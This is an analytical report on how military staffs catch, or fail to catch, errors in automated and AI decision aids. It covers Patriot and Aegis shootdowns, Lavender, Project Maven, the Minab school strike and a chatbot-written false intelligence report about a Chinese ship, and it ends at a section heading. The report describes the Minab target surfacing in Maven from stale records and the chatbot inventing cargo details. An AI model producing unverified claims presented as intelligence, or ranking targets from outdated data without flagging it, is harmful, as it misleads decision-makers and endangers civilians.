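The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times says it describes failed equipment, rushed training and a captain with "low situational awareness" who believed the jets were cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared as unknown contacts even though several pieces of information indicated they were friendly. Some people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored or did not hear the calls, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

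The U.S. Navy's summary lists three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. The investigation also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

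The equipment failures distinguish the Gettysburg case from the Vincennes case, in which the sensors worked well. They can explain why Gettysburg's crew lacked a clear picture, but they don't by themselves explain why the crew treated an unclear picture as hostile.

### Would less trust have helped?

People often conclude from the Patriot shootdowns that crews should trust machines less. Applied to all the cases, this advice gives mixed results.

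| Case | What the system showed | What the crew did | Would less trust in the system have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, altitude | A steady climb | Reported a descent | No. They needed to read the display |
| Iran Air 655, type | "F-14", which a crew member had entered | Treated it as established | Possibly, if someone had asked where the label came from |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted it and fired | Probably, if it had made them wait |
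| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Readied the launchers, which fired | Not by itself. Distrust was the reason for standby |
| F/A-18s, 2024 | Unknown contacts, with signs that they were friendly | Took them for cruise missiles | Probably not. They needed to heed the friendly signs |

In these cases, someone above the crew had decided in advance how to treat an uncertain track, and the decision suited a different situation. This problem has little to do with trust. The Vincennes crew had orders to assume that aircraft from Iran were hostile, though airliners regularly left Bandar Abbas. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Hawley adds that Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it would rarely meet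 a friendly aircraft. The crews had at most a few minutes to notice that these choices did not fit their situation.

The crews also differed in how quickly they could have checked. The Vincennes crew could have seen the correct altitude by glancing at a display, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source. More practice at cross-checking displays might therefore have helped on Vincennes, while the Patriot crew needed working communications and the missing IFF codes.

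### What changed, and whether it worked

Crowe recommended changing the Aegis displays so that the captain could see the most important information in one place, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that treated all tracks from Iran as hostile, and suggested that the Navy study how stress affects crews. These were sensible responses to what went wrong on Vincennes, but the Gettysburg shootdown cannot show whether they worked because that crew made a different mistake.

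After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by challenge and response after take-off, and modifying the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. Both changes would probably have helped, because the Tornado's crew could have followed existing procedures if they had known their IFF had failed.

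The US Air Force made the most drastic change after the F/A-18's loss, withdrawing the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Patriot fired at nothing for the rest of that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission to shoot one down. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

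By then the Army had added an extra layer of oversight for engagement decisions. Its training included situations like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met situations they had not specifically trained for. He gives no error rates, so the training may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them.

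After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy took action against the operators involved, which could include removing a sailor's watch qualification until the sailor earned it again. It also planned to circulate the report to other units.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries are held after disasters, so they cannot show how often crews catch a system's errors. If Patriot had wrongly classified 20 friendly aircraft as missiles during the invasion and crews had held fire on 18 of them, the crews would have caught 90% of the errors. If it had misclassified only the two aircraft that it shot down, they would have caught none. The inquiries into the two losses would read much the same in either case.

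Armed forces rarely record the 18 correct decisions in such an example. Hawley could describe the near misses of 1991 only from anecdotes. Two correct judgments are on record because of shootdowns. Men on Sides recognised the airliner that Vincennes shot down, and Gettysburg's crew decided not to fire at a third jet after the ship had already hit one. When an operator doubts a label, waits 30 seconds and sees it change on an uneventful night, the only record is probably a data tape that nobody reads.

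The recordings were good but incomplete. Fogarty's analysts could not recover what Rogers and his air warfare adviser had selected on their consoles, and they also had to rely on witnesses whose memories may have shifted. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet from before the launch or the impact, but the tapes show that altitude only after the missiles had hit, when the airliner was falling.

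Inquiries can also be lenient or harsh for reasons unrelated to how well a crew detected errors. Crowe had told the public that the airliner was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted this. Crowe then reviewed the inquiry and found no culpable conduct on Vincennes. The Secretary of Defense went further and told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a second official copy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Navy judged Gettysburg's captain far more severely for an error in which nobody died. The two captains faced different threats with different information, so both verdicts may be fair. But the number of crews that inquiries have blamed would be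 a poor measure of how many should have noticed the error.

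## Targeting and intelligence systems in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The Vincennes inquiry published enough for outsiders to compare what the crew believed with what the ship's instruments recorded. Armed forces have published far less about their AI decision aids. Most of what the public knows about how these aids have failed comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the armed forces or the manufacturers dispute some of it. Even so, the accounts often indicate who noticed an error, when, and whether the correction reached the person deciding.

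### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The best-known account of Israel's Lavender system is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to check that the target was a man.

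The 10% error rate comes from the same officers. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Headquarters would have known roughly how many errors the list contained but not which names they were. A 20-second check of the target's sex would catch a case in which a suspect's phone had passed to a woman, but it would almost never catch a man who had been wrongly labelled. The 10% figure may also be too low. One officer complained that the data used to train Lavender had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have passed some errors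 as correct.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts of the review could both be true if officers broke the rules, since the officers described what they did and the army described what its rules require. Records of review times and of the hand-checked sample could settle much of the disagreement, but they are not public.

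In the experiments, Israeli personnel showed no sign of deferring to software more than to human officers. This doesn't contradict Abraham's sources, because an officer whose superiors have told him not to examine the evidence will approve nearly everything, whatever he thinks of the software. Abraham's figures cover only Lavender and can't be used to judge the accuracy of Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets.

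### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began with vision models that search drone footage for people and vehicles. American forces brought these models to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

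The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the models assisted, so Shabibi looks at how civilian harm changed after they arrived, a date he takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. He reports that harm increased after Maven's introduction and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced it. The lack of evidence for a reduction is the more defensible claim, and it is a fair reply to advocates who say that AI has made targeting more accurate. Readers may blame Maven for the increase, but the timing alone cannot justify that conclusion.

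Other things changed at about the same time, including the number of strikes. The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Donald Trump's first four, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*. The annual average rose from 6 to about 55. If each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, annual civilian deaths would have risen about ninefold without any contribution from AI.

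Comparing deaths per strike would solve that problem but would not account for the change in rules. The Trump White House had approved looser rules of engagement. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a drone strike under those rules on 1 April 2018 killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. Staff had watched live video of everyone who got into the pickup truck and logged when each "adult male" entered or left, but they mistook the woman and child for a man. The Pentagon's investigation described confusion and inexperience among them. The strike happened four months after Maven reached Somalia, so a before-and-after comparison would count it in the "after" period, but people watching a screen could have made the same mistake without AI. The mistake was recognised too late to affect the decision to strike.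 The investigators acknowledged the two deaths but found no one at fault and concluded that the task force had followed standard procedures.

Researchers also disagree with the military about how many civilians died. US Africa Command confirms six civilian deaths from its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars has counted 103 incidents that may have killed as many as 170 civilians, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Al Jazeera. Six deaths are too few to reveal much in a comparison of two periods. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, and only the Pentagon could supply the strike records needed.

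A strike in Syria is easier to connect to the decision aid. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm and told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

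If Barakat's account is true, the model may have worked as its designers intended, because there really was a vehicle. The mistake was to infer that its occupants were a threat. A test that scored only detections would count this detection as a success.

### The school in Minab

The most fully reported case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. The building stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound, and American records still listed it as a military facility.

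Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times carried two Bloomberg investigations. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) reports an estimated 120 children killed and nearly 200 dead in all, while *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

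Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility either, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The account below relies largely on anonymous officials who described the investigation to reporters, and a published report could change it.

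The school was fairly easy to identify. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

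At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The New York Times reported that an analyst who thought the building looked like a school told one other person. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

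### From the database to the strike

The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Both are in use, but MIDB remains the authority. According to the Pentagon doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, it is also the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists. A lawyer who checked the Minab site against a no-strike list would therefore probably have consulted the same wrong record, like the second reviewer in the first section's example, who looked at the same screen.

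The table shows the record over the years and then the days before the attack. The sources do not establish the exact order of the last three steps.

| Step | What could have exposed the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Image review, 2019 | A fence, a separate entrance and a playground | An analyst recorded the changes in an unconnected tool |
| Later reviews | The same signs, still visible | Nobody updated the target database |
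| Refresh before the war | A new image of each site | Staff updated mobile and threatening targets first and did not finish |
| Approval for the target list | A warning that the data were years old | Senior commanders approved some targets anyway |
| Maven | A comparison with newer images or public listings | The site emerged among the recommended first-day targets |
| Final reviews | A recent image or an internet search | Reviewers remained confident that the site was military |

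Haste explains only part of this. The 2019 analyst and the later reviewers had years in which someone could have corrected the record. But after diplomacy collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. By comparison, updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets after 2017 had taken more than a year.

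Staff did not have time to refresh every target record, so they started with the targets most likely to be hit first and most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and finished most of those. Fixed sites were a lower priority, and many targets on the strike list still rested on information more than ten years old. This order made sense for protecting American forces, and a missile launcher's last known position goes out of date much faster than a building's. But it left buildings with the oldest records, and some of those buildings had changed use. A plan that also weighed the harm from a mistaken strike would have moved a building near homes or a playground up the queue. But staff could have identified such buildings only by checking recent images, which was the work they lacked time to finish.

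After a command draws up its target list, the commander can order target vetting, a further check in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this check optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began this particular process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

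Centcom's civilian-harm team, which staff cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site either. A review was not mandatory and might not have exposed the error.

### Warnings about old data

CNN reported in July that commanders had received warnings in a targeting system that some Iranian records were years old and needed checking again. Targets with such records could go on the list only with a senior officer's approval. According to Antena 3, three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of the three gave speed as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

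If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had some indication that the information might be wrong, because they received warnings that it was old. The warnings contained nothing more specific, and the 2019 remark that identified the change never reached the commanders.

An age warning is weak evidence that any one building is no longer military, since most naval bases are still naval bases ten years later. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carry such a warning and that 6 of the 600 are no longer military. A commander who rejects all 600 loses 594 valid targets to avoid 6 mistakes. Under pressure to paralyse an enemy on the first day, he may well approve them all, but he could instead ask analysts to check each one briefly. If recent images already exist and each check takes ten minutes, ten analysts could cover all 600 sites in ten hours. These checks would be less thorough than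 the kind of full intelligence review that took more than a year for North Korea, but they might be enough to notice a football pitch.

The warnings are harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's finding that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, because they would have had little reason to rely on Maven if a targeting system was already displaying warnings. The warnings may have appeared in a different system, used by different people. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) places the alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform without identifying it as Maven. Alternatively, a senior officer may have cleared the warning early, so that later reviewers saw only an approved target. That would also explain why confidence in the site's military label remained high through every stage of review,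 as Bloomberg's sources said. Public information is not enough to determine which of these happened, and the two news organisations' sources may simply disagree.

### Whether to blame people or AI

In March, before either Bloomberg investigation, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the fault lay with people who had built target lists over many years. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told him that the compound was probably a "deliberate target", which Centcom selects long in advance, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked over such a site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had looked odd, the usual practice was to request a computer vision comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone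 had done so.

Bloomberg's September sources, who included officials directly involved in the investigation, said that staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also thought that some personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. Work on the target list took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

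The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Both trace the false label to a record that people failed to correct, but they differ over whether the software had any part in what came next. Bloomberg's September account deserves more weight on this point, because its sources were describing what investigators had found, while Albergotti's were largely describing how the process normally works. But "recommended" can mean several things. People supplied the site as a candidate, and Maven may have ranked it highly because the record listed it as part of the IRGC's naval division, which was already high on Centcom's list. Nothing in the September account suggests that Maven misread an image. In the terms of the first section, this was a stale-data deviation in an aid that may otherwise have worked as designed.

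A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. A staff that expects an aid to check its sources will do less checking itself, as the students did in Skitka's simulated cockpit. If the aid has no such function, nobody is checking, and the staff can't tell whether the lack of a warning means the data is sound.

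Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system instructed to search, but Centcom's system already combined many kinds of data, and the school still reached the strike list.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

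The public information may be the most valuable of these additions because it comes from outside the military databases. The MIDB entry for Minab consistently describes an IRGC facility, so an AI model can find a contradiction only by checking the entry against the business listing or a recent image.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the rechecks had caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to evaluate without knowing how many records the software examined, how many of its flags were right and how many wrong records it missed. The flags could also go unheeded, as the earlier warnings did, if commanders are again in a hurry. Some staff had expected Maven to check the records when it apparently didn't. Now that it does, more of them will probably rely on it, so its misses will matter more.

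Maven still cannot correct MIDB, the authoritative database. An analyst who receives a flag can remove the site from the current target list, but someone must change the MIDB record separately. Until then, the next planner and any other system that draws on MIDB can use the old label.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In a case from the same war, someone did catch the error before the operation, though only just. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American military in the spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

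An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and distributed it, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

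Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that it was wrong about the cargo. One source called it "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The second use of AI probably made the error harder to see. Someone reading a chatbot's reply on a screen can tell where it came from, but someone reading the same claim in the format of an ordinary intelligence report has no reason to suspect a language model and will probably trust it as much as other such reports. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the government's AI tools, there is no single standard for checking the tools' output.

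The reason the officials looked again is unknown, though it would be the most useful fact for other staffs. Perhaps somebody noticed an odd phrase or knew the ship, or a commander asked for the original intercepts because boarding a Chinese vessel was so dangerous. If the stakes prompted the check, a similar report about an unremarkable warehouse might have been accepted without one. A routine procedure, if that was the reason, could catch other errors too, although it would be better to apply it before the aircraft take off. What the ship was really carrying is also unknown, as is whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

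One caught error also doesn't show how often staffs catch errors, and the accounts below are impressions rather than measurements. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that a source told CNN such inventions by the tool were not isolated in the intelligence community. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust these tools without enough questioning, and some senior officials blamed AI for increasing the pressure to produce reports quickly.

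### Detection without a route for correction

In a laboratory experiment, a participant who notices a wrong output can press a key to record it, but the Minab analyst had no equivalent way to report an error. The 2019 image review would have counted as a success in such an experiment, because at least one reviewer saw that the building had changed.

A staff's chance of stopping an error is the chance that someone notices it multiplied by the chance that the correction reaches the decision in time. Suppose reviewers notice 70% of wrong records, but only a third of their corrections reach the target database. The organisation then fixes about 23% of the errors. Training that raised detection to 90% would increase that figure to only 30%. Connecting more of the tools, so that two thirds of corrections get through, would increase it to 47% with detection still at 70%. These numbers are hypothetical,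 but they show why a study of individual reviewers can overstate how well a staff is protected. If few corrections get through, detection may eventually fall too, because analysts whose remarks never change anything have little reason to keep making them.

Distance from the decision probably helps explain why the ship and the school had different outcomes. The officials who doubted the ship report were looking at the document the operation depended on, just before it began, and were close enough to the decision to stop it. Seven years and an unconnected database separated the Minab analyst from the commander who approved the strike. The analyst could not have known that the building would matter in 2026, and the commander had no way of knowing about the analyst's remark.

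A correction also has to reach everyone who has the wrong information. The report about the ship had already circulated across the military when officials discovered it was false, and it isn't publicly known whether all recipients were told. If some were not, they may still believe it, and any decision aid that searches old reports could retrieve it as evidence.

If a lawyer had searched for the Minab site online in February and rejected it, the children would have been safe that day. But MIDB would still have listed the building as an IRGC facility, and the next planner to run a list through Maven could have received it as a target again.

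## Controls for adjusting or overriding an aid during operations

An officer who notices that an aid has gone wrong has to decide how much of it to change. She can reject the output in front of her, which takes a second and affects nothing else. She can also ask her commander to suspend the aid, which stops its useful work as well as its mistakes. The table lists these two controls and six between them, from narrow to broad.

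| Control | What it changes | Who could hold it | Status in military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | That item only | Any reviewer | In use. Maven sends a fire order only after a person approves |
| Correct a database record | Every later output that draws on the record | The database's owner, at others' request | In use, but slow and separate from Maven |
| Move a confidence threshold | How many candidates the aid shows | The commander, advised by analysts | Described in a research design, unclear in fielded aids |
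| Add a constraint, such as a protected site | What the aid may propose | Anyone to add one, a higher headquarters to remove one | No-strike lists are in use |
| Reweight objectives | The order of the whole ranking | The commander whose intent the weights express | Prototypes and proposals |
| Switch operating mode | What the system does without approval | The commander, or a crew under standing orders | In use in Patriot and Aegis |
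| Return to an earlier model version | Every output of that model | A technical team at a higher headquarters | Common in commercial software, unclear in fielded aids |
| Suspend the aid | Everything | The unit's commander, or a higher one for the whole force | The US Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot is the nearest precedent |

Public evidence on these controls is thin, and thresholds are one example. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe a French design in which the commander names the three to five most important questions, software raises alerts about them, and staff check the alerts' accuracy and adjust the thresholds. They don't report any unit using this design in an operation. It is also not publicly clear who, if anyone, can change a detection threshold in Maven during a campaign.

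Users of such aids can also change how they work with the model without changing the model itself. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, they can design their own displays and workflows and choose whether steps happen in sequence or in parallel. A staff that runs the legal review alongside the choice of weapon saves time, but the lawyer may approve an outdated version of the plan.

### What each control leaves unfixed

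Rejecting an output does not fix its cause, as with the wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline. A target that the day shift rejects may therefore reappear for the night shift.

Correcting the record is a better remedy if the correction reaches every copy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that classification rules and poor connections often force American air planners to keep separate copies of the target list and the no-strike list. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still schedule a strike on it.

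A constraint protects only the sites that someone has entered, and only at the coordinates they entered. The great advantage of constraints is that an officer can add one without proving that the aid is wrong. An officer who suspects that a building has become a school could block it for a day while an analyst looks for a recent image. Too many constraints may leave the aid with nothing to recommend, but the staff will notice if that happens.

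Broader controls have side effects that are harder to foresee. Switching modes is dangerous if people lose track of the current one. The Patriot officer did, and the order to ready the launchers fired a missile. Reverting to an earlier model version removes the newest faults but restores the old ones, and that version may not have been trained on the enemy's latest camouflage. Thresholds set for one version may also be wrong for another, because a score of 0.8 can mean different things in each.

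Suspending an aid depends on having another way to do the work. If 20 people with Maven have replaced 2,000 without it, those 20 can't return to the old method when the aid fails. They would have to cut the number of targets drastically or keep using an aid they distrust. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* points out that an off switch is also of limited use to people who don't understand what the automation is doing, since they may not know when to press it.

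The right control therefore depends on the fault. Correcting the record or adding a constraint would have kept the school in Minab off the target list, but a higher confidence threshold probably would not have, because the record described the site as military without any sign of doubt. If a model misreads a new kind of decoy, the controls to consider are the threshold and the model version, since correcting records one at a time would achieve little. If a priority is outdated, the weights need to change.

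### The threshold as a command decision

Suppose a vision model scores 2,000 candidate objects, of which 200 are real targets, and the staff sees only those above a threshold.

| Threshold | Candidates shown | Real | False | Share that are real (precision) | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 110 | 100 | 10 | 91% | 100 |
| Loose | 250 | 160 | 90 | 64% | 40 |
| Difference | +140 | +60 | +80 | 43% of those added | −60 |

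The bottom row is the one to use when choosing between the settings. Most of the candidates that the loose setting adds are false, so its overall precision of 64% makes the change seem better than it is. Loosening is worthwhile only if missing a real target is at least a third worse than showing a false one.

Whether it is that much worse depends on how the staff will use the list. If they use it to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone, a false candidate wastes a short flight, and the loose setting is clearly better. If they use it to nominate strikes near a town, a false candidate may lead to a strike that kills a family. But if the missed targets are rocket launchers firing on the commander's own troops, the strict setting leaves 100 of them undetected instead of 40. For a model that detects ambulances, the loose setting is the cautious one, since a false detection only means that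 someone checks a lorry again.

An engineer can measure how many errors each threshold setting produces, but has no special knowledge of how much risk to civilians is acceptable to protect soldiers, and no authority to decide it. If the commander doesn't choose the threshold, the aid will use the supplier's default, which was probably chosen from a test in which no lives were at stake.

The commander also needs to know how many reviewers there are. Suppose they have five and a half working hours in total. They can spend three minutes on each of the 110 candidates from the strict setting, but only 79 seconds on each of the 250 from the loose setting. If they catch 70% of false candidates and wrongly reject 10% of real ones, the final list would contain 90 real targets and 3 false ones with the strict setting, and 144 real and 27 false with the loose setting. But if haste cuts their catch rate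 to 40% with the loose setting, 54 false targets would get through. A commander who loosens the threshold without adding reviewers could therefore get twice as many false targets as he thought he had accepted.

### Setting goals and limits in advance

Commanders can't adjust an aid before every decision, so they have to give it much of their guidance beforehand. Christopher Miller, of the American company Smart Information Flow Technologies, takes as his model the way people instruct a capable subordinate. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five kinds of instruction:

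- a goal to achieve by any available means
- a plan to follow, whatever the outcome
- actions or conditions to avoid
- actions or conditions that the plan must include
- a policy, which states how much different outcomes are worth.

The software must either comply with the first four or report that it can't, whereas with a policy it has to find the option with the highest value.

Miller's "playbook" interfaces are named after the book of moves that a sports team learns so that its coach can call a complicated manoeuvre in a word or two. He built them with several colleagues, including Raja Parasuraman of the gauge-monitoring experiments, who worked on a version for a robot game. In a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, the user might choose "airfield denial", which the software defines as flying in, attacking and flying out, possibly with an attack on air defences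 as well. The user must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then let the planner complete the rest or specify details herself, down to whether the aircraft fly in formation. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is beyond their fuel range, the planner reports the problem.

This order of work might reduce automation bias because the commander, like the West Point cadets, commits herself before she sees what the software recommends. But when Miller wrote his paper, the work was a proof of concept, and no rigorous human trials had tested whether playbooks improve performance. The aircraft prototype supported only two of the five kinds of instruction (plans and required elements). Miller also conceded that delegation can create more work than it saves.

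His policy prototype is closer to a targeting aid's ranking. It allocated scarce communications bandwidth according to the commander's priorities. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 if they came from the reconnaissance task, concerned a particular satellite's data and were going to a particular division. The software went down the list of rules and used the first that matched, so the commander normally had to put specific rules above general ones. If a staff officer reversed these two, every weather request would get 0.2. The mistake would not be obvious, and the reconnaissance unit would wait longer for its forecast.

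People need a way to find such problems without reading every rule. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people work if they have to follow everything it does, and that the terms of the delegation should shape what it reports to them. For an aid that ranks targets, the instructions could require it to show which rule put each target near the top. A commander could then recognise a rule she no longer wanted, even one she had forgotten.

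### Encoding the commander's intent

In 2019 Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force suggested putting part of a joint commander's intent into an AI program. Commanders would give orders to their human subordinates, as they do now, and could also adjust the parameters of everyone's AI advisers.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, made a broader proposal in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They would translate the commander's authority into constraints and weights that apply at every step. They argue that asking a person to approve the final strike is too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. In their model, a system's behaviour has slow components, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast ones, such as reactions to a sudden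 opportunity. A weighting function preserves the slow components and strengthens or dampens the fast ones to suit the situation.

Annett and Giordano's diagnosis is persuasive, and it applies to targeting aids as much as to autonomous weapons. But they only outline a remedy, without explaining how a staff would turn an actual order into weights, and they report no test. The article's text also uses the symbol S for the system's resulting behaviour, while the diagram's caption uses it for supervisory constraints.

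The main objection is that encoded intent becomes outdated. Annett and Giordano class intent among the things that change slowly, but General Franks's priorities in 2003 changed faster than his air planning cycle could follow. A weighting function that preserved his original intent would have made this worse. Encoding also means that ten aids with the same wrong weight will all make the same error, whereas ten battalion commanders who receive a badly worded order will interpret it in different ways, and one may call to ask about it.

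Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that when actions unfold within pre-set constraints, human influence is reduced "at the moment it matters most". They propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, auditable logs, and levels of autonomy that vary with the mission. High-risk situations would get more human involvement, and urgent ones more autonomy with safeguards. But many strikes are both risky and urgent, and Annett and Giordano don't specify which consideration should prevail.

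Written weights can go out of date, as people's orders do, but they are easier to find and change than an assumption in somebody's head. Software could also help by reporting when its instructions no longer fit the situation. Miller expected a real-time playbook to monitor events continually and warn the user if equipment failures, headwinds or enemy countermeasures made the plan unlikely to work.

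That would catch only plans that have become impossible, and would miss those that can still be carried out but no longer serve their purpose. In the earlier example, the captain's own side now needs the bridge, but destroying it is still feasible, so the software would not raise an alert. It could do so only if someone had encoded the reason along with the task, for instance "destroy the bridge to stop the enemy crossing, unless friendly forces plan to use it". Commanders should therefore encode purposes wherever they can, but they can include only the exceptions they think of. To handle the rest, someone must be responsible for updating the encoded version whenever the orders change, and subordinates must be allowed to depart from it when they see that it no longer makes sense.

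### Whether adjustments help

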